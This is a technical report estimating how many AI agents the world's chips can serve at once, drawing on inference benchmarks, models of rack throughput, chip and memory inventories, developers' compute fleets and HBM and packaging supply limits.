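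Measurements of another model show how steep this trade-off can be. InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, tests combinations of chips and serving software. It reruns its tests every night because software updates keep changing the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, which uses the benchmark's original name. For the family of models that includes Kimi K2.6, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports 10,203 tokens per second per GB300 when each user gets 63 tokens per second. When each user gets 143, the total per GB300 falls to 731.

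Dividing the total by the speed shows that the number of users the chip serves falls by a factor of about 32 at the higher speed, assuming that the requests have the same shape. Under the rule that Aschenbrenner borrowed from Steinhardt, making each copy 2.3 times as fast should cut the number of copies by a factor of only about 3.4. The rule therefore greatly underestimates the loss of copies on this hardware, though it might hold better at lower speeds or for systems designed around fast output.

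### AgentX and the reuse of context

For its first months, InferenceX sent only independent requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test for agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 393 sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sessions are much longer than those in AA-AgentPerf. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*.

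To protect privacy, the published recordings contain no prompts or code. They include the length and timing of each request and which parts of the input repeat earlier text, and the benchmark fills in the missing text with artificial tokens. The benchmark also preserves the order of events, so an agent can't send its next request until it has the result of the previous one. A faster server therefore gets through more of the session. In 44% of sessions, the main agent starts subagents that work in parallel. AgentX counts the main agent and its subagents as one client, so 50 clients can have more than 50 requests running at the same time.

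Most of each request repeats earlier text, so the amount of prefill depends on whether the KV cache from the previous turn is still available. AgentX therefore starts each run partway through the sessions, with the caches already filled, and records whether the cache entry for each input token was read from HBM, read from ordinary memory or newly computed.

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the number of sessions depends on memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions on a server with eight B300 chips. Its HBM could hold the caches of about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session, and supplied 91% of the input. A server with eight B200s, which have less memory, could hold 22 million tokens in HBM. With 196 sessions, it also had room for about 112,000 tokens per session, but HBM supplied only 73% of the input, and nearly 20% had to be fetched from ordinary memory.

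The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but its server had room for almost twice as much context because the model's weights take up the same space on both. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up 800 GB. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists B200s with 180 GB and B300s with 270 GB, or 1.44 TB and 2.16 TB per server. Loading the weights leaves 640 GB free on the B200 server and 1,360 GB on the B300 server, about 2.1 times as much. If a model barely fits on a server, a little more memory can therefore allow many more agents.

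Moving caches to ordinary memory helps only up to a point. Quilici and colleagues found that on H200 servers, which have less HBM, relying on ordinary memory at high loads led to unreasonable delays.

### Epoch AI's model of a rack

No benchmark covers every AI model, context length and chip, so Epoch AI built a mathematical model in May 2026 and fitted it to InferenceX data. Its main example is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, serving Kimi K2.6 to B users at once. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and has 13.4 TB of HBM, which it can read at 576 TB per second.

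As in Erdil's formula, whichever takes longer, calculation or data movement, limits speed, but Epoch AI calculates both times for prefill as well as decoding.

| | Calculation | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B ms |
| Decoding, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B ms | 868 + 0.5 × B ms |

In prefill, the rack reads the 500 GB of weights once, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and uses them for all 8,000 tokens of every user. With 500 users, moving the data takes just over a millisecond and the calculations take half a second. In decoding, moving the data takes longer than the calculations, because the rack reads the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, and also reads every user's cache each time. With 500 users, the weight and cache reads together take 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the calculations.

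Prefill is limited by calculation and decoding by bandwidth, so operators overlap them with a method called chunked prefill. This cuts long inputs into pieces and processes them while the rack decodes for other users, when the processors would otherwise be waiting for data. A full cycle then takes as long as the total calculation or the total data movement, whichever is longer.

Epoch AI's post gives two values for the calculation time in decoding: 0.3 × B milliseconds where it derives the number and 0.5 × B where it adds up the cycle. The inputs support the lower value. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and during decoding each head compares the new token with 512 stored numbers for every earlier token, then combines another 512. At an average context of 8,500 tokens, attention takes

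2 × (512 + 512) × 8,500 × 64 × 61 = 68 billion operations

per output token. The rack does these in 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, which takes 0.19 microseconds. The active weights need another 64 billion operations in 4-bit arithmetic, or 0.09 microseconds. The total is 0.28 microseconds per token, or about 0.3 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. The 0.5 may have slipped in from the data-movement column, where it also appears.

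With 0.3, total calculation time is 1.3 × B milliseconds and total data movement time is 869 + 0.5 × B. The two are equal at about 1,090 users, rather than the 870 that Epoch AI gives. Beyond that point, total output levels off at about 770,000 tokens per second instead of 670,000. Epoch AI's headline figures come from a more detailed version, in which attention can't fully overlap with the other work, so the error may not affect them.

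### Speculative decoding and calibration

The detailed model also includes speculative decoding, in which the main model checks tokens drafted by a small model or by an extra module of its own. Each accepted token saves a pass through memory, but checking the drafts takes extra computation, so the method helps only while the processors have spare capacity.

Epoch AI estimates the gain from speculative decoding at a factor of 3 for decoding with a given number of users, and at 1.6 to 2 for the whole process, because prefill gets no faster. How many proposed tokens the main model accepts depends on the text, which is a problem for a benchmark that uses artificial tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that AgentX solves this by imposing an acceptance rate measured in a separate test.

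MLCommons (2026) announced an MLPerf test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that permitted speculative decoding. Two months later, Artificial Analysis called its benchmark the first to allow the methods that providers use in production, including speculative decoding, cache reuse and separate chips for prefill and decoding. Given the earlier MLPerf test, it could at most be the first to allow these methods in combination.

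Epoch AI corrected its model for real-world losses using 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX. K2.5 appears to have the same design as K2.6. The fit uses efficiencies of 65% for calculation and 30% for bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token for communication and scheduling. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with each other.

These losses lower the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. (Elsewhere the post gives the uncorrected figure as 610,000.) At Epoch AI's minimum speed of 35 tokens per second per user, 400,000 tokens per second is enough for about 11,400 users, or nearly 160 per chip.

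Before the correction, the model overestimated the individual runs by a factor of five on average, although the correction looks modest. The error was smaller for runs with high throughput, but the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figure of 400,000 is partly an extrapolation. It is consistent with an MLPerf result listed by NVIDIA, in which a GB200 rack produced 486,141 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is smaller than Kimi K2.6 and the benchmark's requests have a different shape, so the match supports little more than the order of magnitude.

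### The same rack serving agents

Long contexts reduce the number of agents a rack can serve by more than a factor of ten. If each agent has a context of 128,000 tokens, the longest that Epoch AI considers, its cache takes up 4.5 GB at 35 kB per token. The rack has 12.9 TB of memory left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 2,900 agents.

The rack can't decode for all of them at 35 tokens per second each. At that speed, it has 28.6 milliseconds to produce each agent's next token. The fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds, which leaves 23.6 for reading memory. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, the rack reads 173 TB per second, or 4.1 TB in that time. The weights account for 0.5 TB, and the remaining 3.6 TB is enough for the caches of about 800 agents, or 11 per chip.

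Prefill can lower the number further. If the rack had to process all 128,000 tokens again for every 1,000 tokens of output, calculation speed would become the limit. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate for such requests works out to about 10,400 tokens per second per rack, enough for 300 agents.

Cache reuse largely removes this problem. In the AgentX runs on B300 and B200 servers, the system had to process only about 8% of the input afresh. For a context of 128,000 tokens, that is roughly 10,000 new tokens per request. Under the same formulas and at 65% efficiency, the calculations for 800 agents would take about half of the rack's time if each request produced 1,000 tokens, and nearly 90% if each produced 444, the AgentX median. The rack could still serve 800 agents in both cases, though only just in the second.

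| Assumption for one GB200 rack, 128,000-token contexts | Agents |
|---|---|
| Memory holds every agent's context, at any speed | 2,900 |
| All agents decode at 35 tokens per second, with cache reuse | 800 |
| As above, but the rack reprocesses the whole context for each request | 300 |

Speculative decoding could raise the middle figure a lot. If each pass yields three tokens, the rack has 86 milliseconds per pass instead of 28.6, which is long enough to read its entire memory. Bandwidth would then no longer be the limit, and memory capacity would allow 2,900 agents. But the rack would also need to check the drafts and run prefill for more than three times as many agents. It can't calculate fast enough to do that at the rates above, so the real number would lie between the middle figure and 2,900.

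The figure of 800 agents counts only agents that are writing at the same time. If agents spent half their time waiting for tools, the rack could serve about 1,600, provided that it kept the waiting agents' caches in memory and could compute their prefill fast enough. Extra memory can hold the contexts of waiting agents even if the chips can't read it any faster, which helps explain why the B300 server could take on so many more sessions than the B200 server in AgentX. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for about 4,500 of these contexts, but its bandwidth is the same as the GB200 rack's. Without pauses or speculative decoding, it too would serve only about 800 agents at 35 tokens per second.

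### Comparing generations of chips

To estimate how many agents a mixed stock of chips can serve, an analyst needs to know each type's relative capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has about 1,000 new tokens to process on top of the 262,000 in the cache. The index accounts for calculation speed, memory capacity, bandwidth, communication between chips and low-precision arithmetic. The eightfold lead of the GB300 over the H200 mentioned earlier comes from this index. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index gives the next generation, the VR200 in the Vera Rubin platform, about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

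The index's factor of 8 is plausible, since a simple calculation gives a factor between 3.6 and about 17, depending on how the H200s store the model's weights. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kB per token, a context of 262,000 tokens takes up 9.2 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 TB of memory. If it stores the weights in 4 bits, it has room for about 68 of these contexts, or 8.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has room for about 2,200, or 30 per chip, which is 3.6 times as many. But H200s have no 4-bit arithmetic, so an operator might store the weights in 8 bits. The weights would then take up 1 TB, leaving room for only 14 contexts on the server, and the GB300's advantage per chip would grow to a factor of about 17.

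Benchmarks often show larger gaps:

| Comparison | Source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 to H200, per chip | Li's index | 8 |
| GB300 to H200, per chip, DeepSeek V4 Pro | AA-AgentPerf | 41 |
| GB300 to H200, per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | AA-AgentPerf | 24 |
| GB300 to H200, per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia, on AgentX | up to 15 |
| GB300 to H200, per megawatt, Kimi K3 | Nvidia, on AgentX | up to 80 |
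| Vera Rubin to GB300, per chip | Li's index | 2.2 |
| Vera Rubin to GB300, per chip, Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second | MLPerf Endpoints (provisional) | 28 to 32 |
| Vera Rubin to GB300, per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second | Nvidia, on AgentX | up to 30 |

The AgentX ratios come from a post by NVIDIA, which has an interest in making its new chips look good. MLPerf has a range because the figure is 28 when counting tokens and 32 when counting queries.

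Software explains part of the gap, since the index doesn't account for how well engineers have tuned the software for each chip. Quilici and colleagues note that Nvidia and the maintainers of the main open serving program had put little work into running Kimi K3 on Hopper chips. The model's size also contributes to the gap. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, more than the memory of a server with eight H200s, so the operator has to spread the model over several servers with slower connections between them.

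Vera Rubin's hardware can't explain a factor of around 30. NVIDIA rates the new chip at 50 million billion 4-bit operations per second, only 3.3 times as many as a GB300. The large ratios come from tests at speeds probably close to the older chip's limit, where it can serve very few users. A factor of 2.2 seems a better guide to how many more agents each new chip will serve at ordinary speeds, with well-tuned software on both chips.

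The index is more useful for ratios than for absolute numbers. When Epoch AI compared it with measurements of Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. An error that affects all chips by the same factor would leave the ratios unchanged, but this check covered only one chip.

### Closed models

All these benchmarks run open models, because testers need the weights to load them onto their own hardware. The agents that most companies pay for run on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't publish the models' parameter counts or cache sizes. An outsider can measure how fast such a model writes, but can't tell from a speed of 40 tokens per second, for example, whether ten users or a hundred share each chip.

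AgentX gets closer than the other tests because its sessions were recorded from people using a closed model, but it replays them on open models. SemiAnalysis notes that the recordings also miss provider-side details, including hidden reasoning, tools that run on the provider's servers, and exactly how the model splits text into tokens. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 because they believe the models have a similar number of parameters. Even if they are right, models of the same size can need very different amounts of memory per token of context, as the ninefold gap between Kimi K2.6's cache and that of a conventional design shows.

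Large developers may also use hardware that the benchmarks don't cover. AgentX launched without results for Google's TPUs, the chips Google runs its own models on. Large developers also write their own serving software, which could be better than the open programs in the benchmarks.

Prices allow a rough comparison of what open and closed models cost to serve. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make a GPT-5.5 token nearly four times as expensive to produce. If agents used both models in the same way, the rack that serves 800 agents with Kimi K2.6 would serve about 200 with GPT-5.5.

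## Inventories of chips and memory

To estimate how many agents can run at once, an analyst needs the number of agents per chip, which a benchmark gives, and the number of chips. No company publishes a full count of chips, but estimates from company accounts suggest that the world's AI chips had a combined rated speed equal to that of roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. The number of agents these chips can run is much less certain. For the chips shipped through 2027, Epoch AI's estimates range from about 33 million agents to 1.9 billion, depending mostly on the model.

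### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers the largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its estimates for Nvidia start from revenue. For example, a company that earned $40 billion from AI chips in a quarter at an average price of $40,000 sold a million chips. If the average price was actually $30,000, it sold a third more.

The average price is the least reliable input, because companies report revenue for a whole business segment rather than for each chip, as Epoch AI notes, and the mix of chips changes quickly. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue in January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below a tenth.

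Nvidia has disclosed total shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so its figures are the most reliable in the database. Epoch AI's figures for Google's TPUs rely on an estimate of the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies them. The figures for Huawei come from outside analysts. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain, although Amazon has disclosed one total and its large data centres set a minimum. Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two.

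Memory is harder to count than calculation speed. Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 and the H200, which have the same rated speed, so the mix doesn't affect the total in H100e. But an H200 has 141 GB of HBM and an H100 has 80 GB, so the mix does affect total memory. To estimate memory bandwidth, Epoch AI models the switch from the H100 to the H200 with an S-shaped curve anchored to six public data points.

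The database counts chips that are ready for installation, including those not yet running. In its estimates for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, a delay of one quarter leaves about a fifth of it idle. The database also never removes old chips, but this inflates the total only slightly because sales from the last two years make up most of it.

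### The size of the stock

In January 2026, The Decoder reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The actual total at the end of 2025 was probably higher, since Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by then.

The inputs to *Is a compute crunch coming?* imply a larger total. Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025 and estimated that they provided roughly 40% of the world's calculation speed. A GB200 has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. If a GB300 has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB200, these 3.4 million chips are equivalent to 8.6 million H100s, and the world's whole stock is equivalent to about 21.5 million.

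| Part of the stock | Date | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300 | End of 2025 | 3.4 million | 8.6 million |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | Early 2026 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
| TPUs shipped by Broadcom | Third quarter of 2026 | 0.8 million | 2 million |

The stock's total computing power grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, it would have reached about 35 million H100e by the middle of 2026. Additions have continued since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the Broadcom shipments in the table had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

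The GB200 and GB300 racks alone contain about 800 million GB of HBM. According to The Decoder, the 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's power figures include only the chips' rated maximum draw. A data centre typically needs about twice as much, so the total would be over 20 gigawatts.

### What the Blackwell racks can serve

In the May 2026 article, Epoch AI applied its model of a rack to all 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, with Kimi K2.6 on every one. Dividing the resulting output by the minimum speed of 35 tokens per second gives the number of streams, or copies writing at the same time:

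| Input and output per request | Tokens per second | Streams | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 168 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Every row uses the same chips, model and minimum speed, but the shortest requests allow 40 times as many streams as the longest. Part of this gap arises because the table leaves out cache reuse, which lets a rack serve about 800 agents at 128,000 tokens instead of 300. Including cache reuse would raise the bottom row to about 38 million streams and reduce the gap to a factor of 15.

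The other 60% of the world's calculation speed would add fewer agents than its share suggests. By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of all rated speed but 73% of the capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Each H100e of Blackwell hardware could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as an H100e of other chips. If the same ratio held at the end of 2025, including the rest of the world's chips would raise the total from 38 million to about 60 million.

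### Chips shipped through 2027

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a longer-range estimate based on memory supply. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can serve. With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs continuously works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so this is about 33 million to 170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents.

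The last figure can be converted into a number of chips. AA-AgentPerf measured 57.5 agents per GB300 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, the hardware would amount to about 33 million GB300s. These would contain 9.5 billion GB of HBM, 12 times as much as the Blackwell racks had at the end of 2025.

It would also follow that Li and Bye's range for frontier models corresponds to between one and five agents per chip. Other evidence gives similar numbers:

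| Model and workload | Agents per GB300 | Agents on 33 million GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low estimate | 1 | 33 million |
| Frontier models, high estimate | 5 | 170 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token contexts, 35 tokens per second | 11 | 370 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in AA-AgentPerf | 57.5 | 1.9 billion |

Nvidia reported one agent per chip for Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints. If a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi K2.6 token, the third row falls to about three agents per chip, near the middle of the frontier range. The bottom row reflects lighter work as well as a cheaper model. AA-AgentPerf's requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, according to Nvidia, but average only about 27,000. Longer contexts would probably bring the total well below 1.9 billion, even with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

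These totals are based on the assumptions that every chip runs agents rather than trains models, and that every gigabyte of HBM is equally useful. But much of the memory shipped in 2025 went into older chips, which support fewer agents per gigabyte. A GB300 has twice the memory of an H200 but eight times its estimated capacity for agents, so a gigabyte in an H200 supports only a quarter as many. Newer chips could offset this if their capacity for agents grows faster than their memory.

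The chips also need data centers with enough power to run them. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI put server power at 1,944 watts per GB300, plus about 14% for other computing equipment. At that rate, 33 million GB300s would need 73 gigawatts before cooling, so the agents may not be able to run until well after the memory ships.

### What the agents would have to earn

Li and Bye compared their estimate with the revenue of AI companies. If a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current API prices (the prices charged for using a model through its programming interface), it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Leading AI companies' revenues have recently grown fivefold a year, and would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that continued. Serving the customers who paid that amount would take only 4% to 8% of the hardware at current prices.

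Dividing the trillions of dollars across a fifth of 33 million chips, running all year, gives between $45 and $92 per chip-hour. An hour of an agent's work costs the same amount if each chip runs one agent, and between $9 and $18 if each chip runs five.

These earnings per chip look high. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024, or roughly $5 for an hour of a GB300's rated speed. If half of an API price is profit, as Epoch AI guessed for OpenAI, a GB300 should earn around $10 an hour, not $45 or more. Profit margins at list prices may be much larger than that guess, or large customers may pay much less than the list price. A chip may also serve fewer frontier agents than the estimate assumes, or stand idle for much of the day, in which case 33 million to 170 million would be too high.

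API prices could also fall before the hardware arrives. A reader of Li and Bye's post objected that these prices halve every quarter, which he called well established but did not source. Five quarters of such cuts would divide revenue by 32, so the same work would earn $80 billion to $170 billion a year. Customers could then afford many more agents, but the developers would struggle to pay for the chips.

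### Who uses the chips

No single company controls the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned the chips or rented them:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
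| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, after a short delay. The result depends heavily on that mix, because a megawatt of computing equipment runs about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore run anywhere from 1.3 million H100 equivalents, if all the chips were H100s, to 2.3 million, if all were GB200s.

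As a check, Epoch AI estimated the same fleet from current rental prices and OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. That gave 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods differ more, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI, as a competitor, has reasons to skew it. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but 1.4 gigawatts is about 75% of OpenAI's capacity. Rapid growth late in the year and Anthropic's use of cheaper chips could each explain some of this gap. Evidence from Amazon's data centres independently supports the figure. An Indiana campus widely reported to serve Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2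 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025.

The difficulty for Google DeepMind and Meta is dividing each parent company's chips among its AI laboratory, its other businesses and, in Google's case, its cloud customers.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 28% of a stock of 21.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The September medians for those three total 3.5 million H100e, which is 24% of The Decoder's 15 million but 17% of 21.5 million. On either total, most of the stock served other users, such as cloud customers and the advertising systems of large technology companies.

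Leading developers can also use only part of their own fleets to run agents. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and development, which had received a larger share in 2024. Most of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

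### If OpenAI ran only agents

OpenAI could quickly increase its AI population by moving all its chips to inference. Estimating the result requires dividing its 1.74 million H100e by chip type. Epoch AI's model gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell chip at the end of 2025, which implies about 640,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells if older chips are left out.

If a Hopper chip serves an eighth as many agents as a Blackwell, OpenAI's fleet is equivalent to about 510,000 GB300s. At one to five frontier agents per GB300, it could run between 0.5 million and 2.6 million agents. The uncertainty in the estimate of OpenAI's fleet changes these numbers by less than 30% in either direction, which is much less than the fivefold uncertainty about agents per chip.

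The same fleet could run about 5.7 million agents using Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts at 35 tokens per second. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and the AA-AgentPerf workload, it could run about 26 million, with 25 million on the Blackwells and fewer than a million on the more numerous Hoppers. A company that wanted as many agents as possible would gain more by switching to a model that needs less hardware per agent than by giving up research, which would only double the number.

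Between 0.5 million and 2.6 million agents would work as many hours as 2 million to 11 million full-time employees. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 7 million workers is within this range, but it was based only on OpenAI's inference chips, which Epoch AI put at about 480,000 H100e. The earlier estimate therefore implies two to twelve times as much work per H100e as the newer one. Its method did not account for the memory that long contexts need.

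OpenAI used about 8% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. If someone stole its best model and ran it on all the other chips too, about 12 times as many copies could run at once, assuming a similar mix of hardware. This is an upper limit, since the thief would need access to everyone's data centres.

Developers' fleets have kept growing. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending grows fourfold a year. If the price of computing power stayed constant, OpenAI's 2026 budget would pay for a fleet that could run roughly 1.5 million to 8 million frontier agents.

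### Why the growth rates differ

Published estimates of how fast the hardware grows range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put the average growth of the stock since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. More recent figures are lower for calculation speed and higher for agents:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation speed of the stock | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
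| Calculation speed sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Calculation speed of the stock | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Agent capacity of the stock | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Agent capacity sold each quarter | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Kimi K2.6 tokens, Epoch AI's May projection | 2026 to 2032 | 3.4-fold |

Emberson's average includes a surge in sales in 2023, when the stock was still small. Since 2024, the total calculation speed of the chips sold each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually. A stock that consists mostly of recent sales eventually grows at the same rate as those sales, so 2.6-fold annual growth in the stock is about what one would expect by now.

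Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold while the stock of H100e grew 2.6-fold, because the mix of chips also changed. The average H100e could therefore serve 77% more agents than a year earlier. If the stock in mid-2025 had contained no Blackwell chips, their rise to half of the total would have increased the average by about 85%. But Nvidia had already been selling Blackwells for several months, so their growing share can't explain the whole increase. Newer designs probably account for the rest. By mid-2026, the B300 and GB300 provided 47% of the world's agent capacity, and Google's TPU v7 provided another 14%. The 90% interval for growth in agent capacity, 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware. It doesn't cover possible errors in the index's estimates of how well each chip serves agents.

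Epoch AI's projection of 3.4-fold annual growth assumes that racks process each request's whole input, which takes a lot of calculation, while the index assumes that nearly all of the input is already in the cache. Epoch AI had found that the world's calculation speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and it expected the slower of the two to limit growth in the long run. Calculation speed then grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so the projection is probably too high for work that depends on calculation. It was too low for agents that reuse their caches.

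The stock's agent capacity is unlikely to keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the stock's growth should move towards that lower rate as new chips make up more of the total. That rate may fall too, because the VR200 has 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300, whereas the GB300 has 8 times that of the H200. Over two years, annual growth of 4.6-fold would multiply the number of agents by 21, compared with 11 for 3.3-fold growth and 7 for 2.6-fold.

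## Records of chip and memory production

The number of agents can keep growing this fast only if manufacturers add more accelerators every year. In late 2026, memory is the main limit on accelerator production. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have already promised much of their output for the next two years, and a new factory takes two to three years to build. Towards 2030, the supply of machines that print patterns on chips may limit production more than memory does.

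### The steps and how long they take

A chip starts as a silicon wafer, on which a factory builds up dozens of patterned layers. For each pattern, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, explains why these machines are slow to produce. Each needs about 18 nearly flawless mirrors, which the supplier Zeiss makes in small numbers. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. (Patel runs SemiAnalysis.)

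TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the industry produced 3.2 to 3.5 million of these wafers in the period that supplied the chips of 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and each gigabyte takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The 288 GB of HBM in a GB300 therefore takes as much wafer area as 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary memory. TSMC packages processors and HBM together using a process called CoWoS.

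| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Processor dies, in an existing factory | 10 to 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| HBM and packaging, in existing factories | About 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| New chip or memory factory | 2 to 3 years |
| EUV machine ordered in late 2026 | Often 2028 |

The range for processor dies comes from two Epoch AI estimates, the shorter of which starts the clock when the wafer is finished.

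### Why memory and packaging ran short first

According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI's more detailed quarterly account gives slightly lower shares of about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for wafers.

These shares show how much more of each input the four designers could have obtained at the expense of other products. If TSMC's other customers had given up a tenth of their advanced wafers, the designers would have had about three quarters more wafers. If everyone else had given up all their HBM, the designers would have had only 11% more HBM. Extra processor dies would have been useless without matching memory and packaging.

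Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the four designers' spending on chip components also rose, from 55% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, when they spent $31.5 billion on HBM alone. One reason is that a B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in an H100.

Packaging was in shorter supply than HBM at first. The four designers used 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Capacity rose from around 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 at the end of 2025, and industry analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. The designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% figure depends on guesses about Nvidia's memory stock, so the full-year share of 90% is more reliable.

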